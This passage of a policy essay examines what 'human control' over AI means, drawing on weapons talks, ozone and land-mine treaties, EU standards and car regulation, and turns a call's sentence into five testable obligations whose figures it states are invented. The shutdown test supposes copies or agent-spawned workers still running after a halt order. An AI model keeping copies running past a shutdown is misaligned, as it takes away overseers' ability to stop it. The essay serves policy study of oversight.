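
- Safety and precision: the person belongs wherever the evidence shows that she reduces mistakes.
- Responsibility and accountability: the organisation can assign the role almost arbitrarily, as long as the assignment is clear.
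- Morality and dignity: on most accounts, a person must be the last link before a machine kills someone.
- Democratic engagement and consent: the people affected must understand a decision well enough to challenge it.
- Institutional stability: the appearance of control may be enough. A backup driver might reassure pedestrians even if she makes a self-driving car no safer.

Nominal control fails at the first purpose but could succeed at the last, so we can't judge the hospital's clerk until someone states the purpose of her role. The September call mentions risks to safety and security. If safety is its only purpose, governments should remove people from decisions wherever tests show that human involvement makes those decisions less safe. Many of the signatories would probably refuse, which suggests that they also care about purposes they didn't state.

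### What open wording has produced

The weapons talks provide some support for Crootof, because the discussion became more precise even though the phrase has been left open to interpretation for more than a decade. In September 2026 the ICRC told delegates that the law doesn't necessarily require direct human control over a weapon, but does require people to control its effects in a particular attack.

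But the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript from the same week, shows that the dispute continues. Israel preferred "control and human judgment" because the older phrase, "human judgment and control", might suggest that a person must control the weapon throughout its operation. Singapore objected to a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout, saying that this "seems to contradict the very notion of autonomy" and that nobody could do it in the seconds available to an air-defence system. Canada didn't think that all the listed control measures had to be applied together, while the ICRC said that all of them were necessary.

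At the review conference in November, some delegations wouldn't accept "negotiate", so the conference chose "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported. Open wording kept all these governments in the talks, but they now disagree about the newer phrases as well. A precise text might have done no better, since any one government could have blocked it. Still, it is hard to name a weapon that a government gave up because of the phrase.

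Vague wording worked better for the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised little more than "appropriate measures" and cooperation. Two and a half years later, the Montreal Protocol set percentage cuts for particular chemicals, and every member of the United Nations has since joined it. The vague agreement was useful because a measurable one soon followed. But human control over AI is harder to measure than tonnes of chemicals.

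Standards bodies are supposed to solve this problem by turning legal phrases into tests. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act by April 2025, including one on human oversight. They missed the deadline, and the Commission gave the delay as a reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. Singapore AISI has taken a useful first step by treating interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles, since an inspector can test interruptibility much more easily.

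Car regulators have written more precise rules. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane automatically. Such a car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, have shown in the past 30 seconds that the driver is able to take over. When the car asks the driver to take over, it must normally allow ten seconds before it starts bringing itself to a safe stop. Inspectors can test whether a car meets these requirements. But a driver can blink without paying attention, so a precise rule can also produce nominal control if it tests whether a person is present and not whether they are paying attention.

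### The September sentence, five ways

The sentence in the call is "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." The table gives one rewritten version for each sense of human control. All the numbers are invented.

| Sense | Obligation | Inspector's test |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown ability | A company that runs a frontier model must be able to halt every copy on its computers within an hour. | Twice a year, without warning, the inspector orders a halt and looks for copies, or agents they created, that are still running after an hour. |
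| Correction | A developer must repair a serious fault within 30 days of a report, in every copy it runs, or withdraw the model. | The inspector tries 200 new cases of the same kind, which the developer hasn't seen. The fault must not appear in any of them. |
| Goal-setting | An organisation that uses an AI agent must name the person who sets its goals, and the agent must follow a new goal within a day. | The inspector has that person change a goal, then checks whether the agent's next 100 decisions serve the new one. |
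| Oversight of individual actions | An organisation that uses an AI agent must have a trained employee approve every payment above €10,000 and every deletion of records. | Over a month, the inspector slips 50 bad actions into the queue. The employee must reject at least 45. |
| Meaningful human control | An organisation that uses AI in decisions that could kill someone must name a person who understands the system, can stop it and will answer for the result. | The inspector describes 20 past situations, and the named person must say correctly in at least 16 whether the system failed. |

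No government or company has responded to these versions. The objections below are inferences from what governments and companies have said and done elsewhere.

The ability to shut models down would cost the least. A company that earns $20 billion a year from its models would lose about $4.6 million in revenue from two one-hour halts, and its customers would also lose money and complain. The company would also need a complete list of its running copies, which OpenAI evidently lacked in July. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral have already promised shutdown mechanisms, so refusing would be awkward for them. China might object if the obligation extended to copies that other people had downloaded, because its ambassador urged countries at the UN Security Council in September to promote open-source models. Business Standard's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) also reports that the White House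 science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any "new global governance structure" there. The United States would therefore probably object to an international inspector whatever the test was.

Correction would cost much more, because developers often can't find the cause of a fault and retraining may create new ones. Thirty days might be too short for a proper repair, so a developer might just train the model to refuse anything that resembled the reported case. The test isn't very demanding either. If a fault appears in none of 200 cases, its true rate could still be about 1.5%, which is a lot of faults in a model that answers millions of questions a day. Every developer would have reason to object to this version, and those that publish weights would fear that the next draft would cover downloaded copies.

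The goal-setting version would cost little money, but someone would have to decide whose goals count. The hospital could name its director. For a frontier model, the US government wouldn't want a company to hold that power over military uses, as its dispute with Anthropic showed. Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates endorsed the call, but they might hesitate if the sentence gave the power to the public, since their citizens can't vote their rulers out.

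The main cost of approving individual actions would be reviewers' wages. Fifty reviewers, enough to check about 6,000 actions a day, would cost about €2.5 million a year at €50,000 each. Companies that sell agents would object because their customers buy agents to save on wages. They would have a better argument if regulators extended the list to defensive software. Crootof warns that requiring human approval of every action would dangerously impede cyber defence, where attacks move faster than people can. Singapore endorsed the call but would probably make the same argument, judging by what it said about air defence.

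Meaningful human control would be the hardest version to staff. Someone guessing would pass the test only about once in 170 attempts, so the named person would need to have studied the system's failures. That person would also want a high salary for taking the blame. Crootof also points out that a named person may not be criminally liable when a weapon does something unexpected, because international criminal law requires wilful conduct. She proposes "war torts" instead, under which the state would pay the victims. Türkiye, another signatory of the call, would probably refuse this version for its armed forces, judging by its recorded statement in Geneva.

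### What would settle it

The argument over precise wording depends on how many signatures it loses and how much more it changes what signatories do, both of which could be measured. Land mines provide some evidence. In 1996 governments adopted a protocol that restricted anti-personnel mines but allowed many of them, and the United States, Russia, China and India all joined it. A separate treaty the following year banned these mines outright, and more than 160 countries joined, but not those four. Its members have destroyed over 50 million stockpiled mines. The precise rule lost the most powerful signatories and apparently changed conduct more among the rest, although countries that had little use for mines were probably quicker to sign. In 2025, five of Russia's neighbours had to announce publicly that they would leave the treaty, whereas a government can change its mind about "human control"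 without telling anyone.

The evidence from AI is thinner. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both backed an early statement that AI risk should be a global priority, but neither joined the 2025 call for "red lines", according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. That call asked for rules that were both clearer and binding, so we can't tell which of these put them off. In July 2026, Amodei and more than a thousand people at AI companies did sign a letter asking for a new approach to regulating automated AI development, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

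Finland and Norway could find out more by keeping their sentence and attaching the five versions as optional annexes for governments to sign separately. The number of signatures on each annex would show how much support is lost by making the sentence that precise. It would be harder to learn about conduct this way, because most frontier developers are based in the United States and China, which haven't signed even the vague sentence.

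Companies would be better subjects. Inspectors could time how long each company takes to halt every copy of a model, invite all of them to accept the one-hour limit, and time them again a year later. They would need the first measurement because companies that were already fast would be the most willing to accept. If the companies that accepted the limit improved much more than those that had only promised "shutdown mechanisms", that would be good evidence for precise wording. If both groups improved equally, or neither did, the wording probably matters less than either side thinks.
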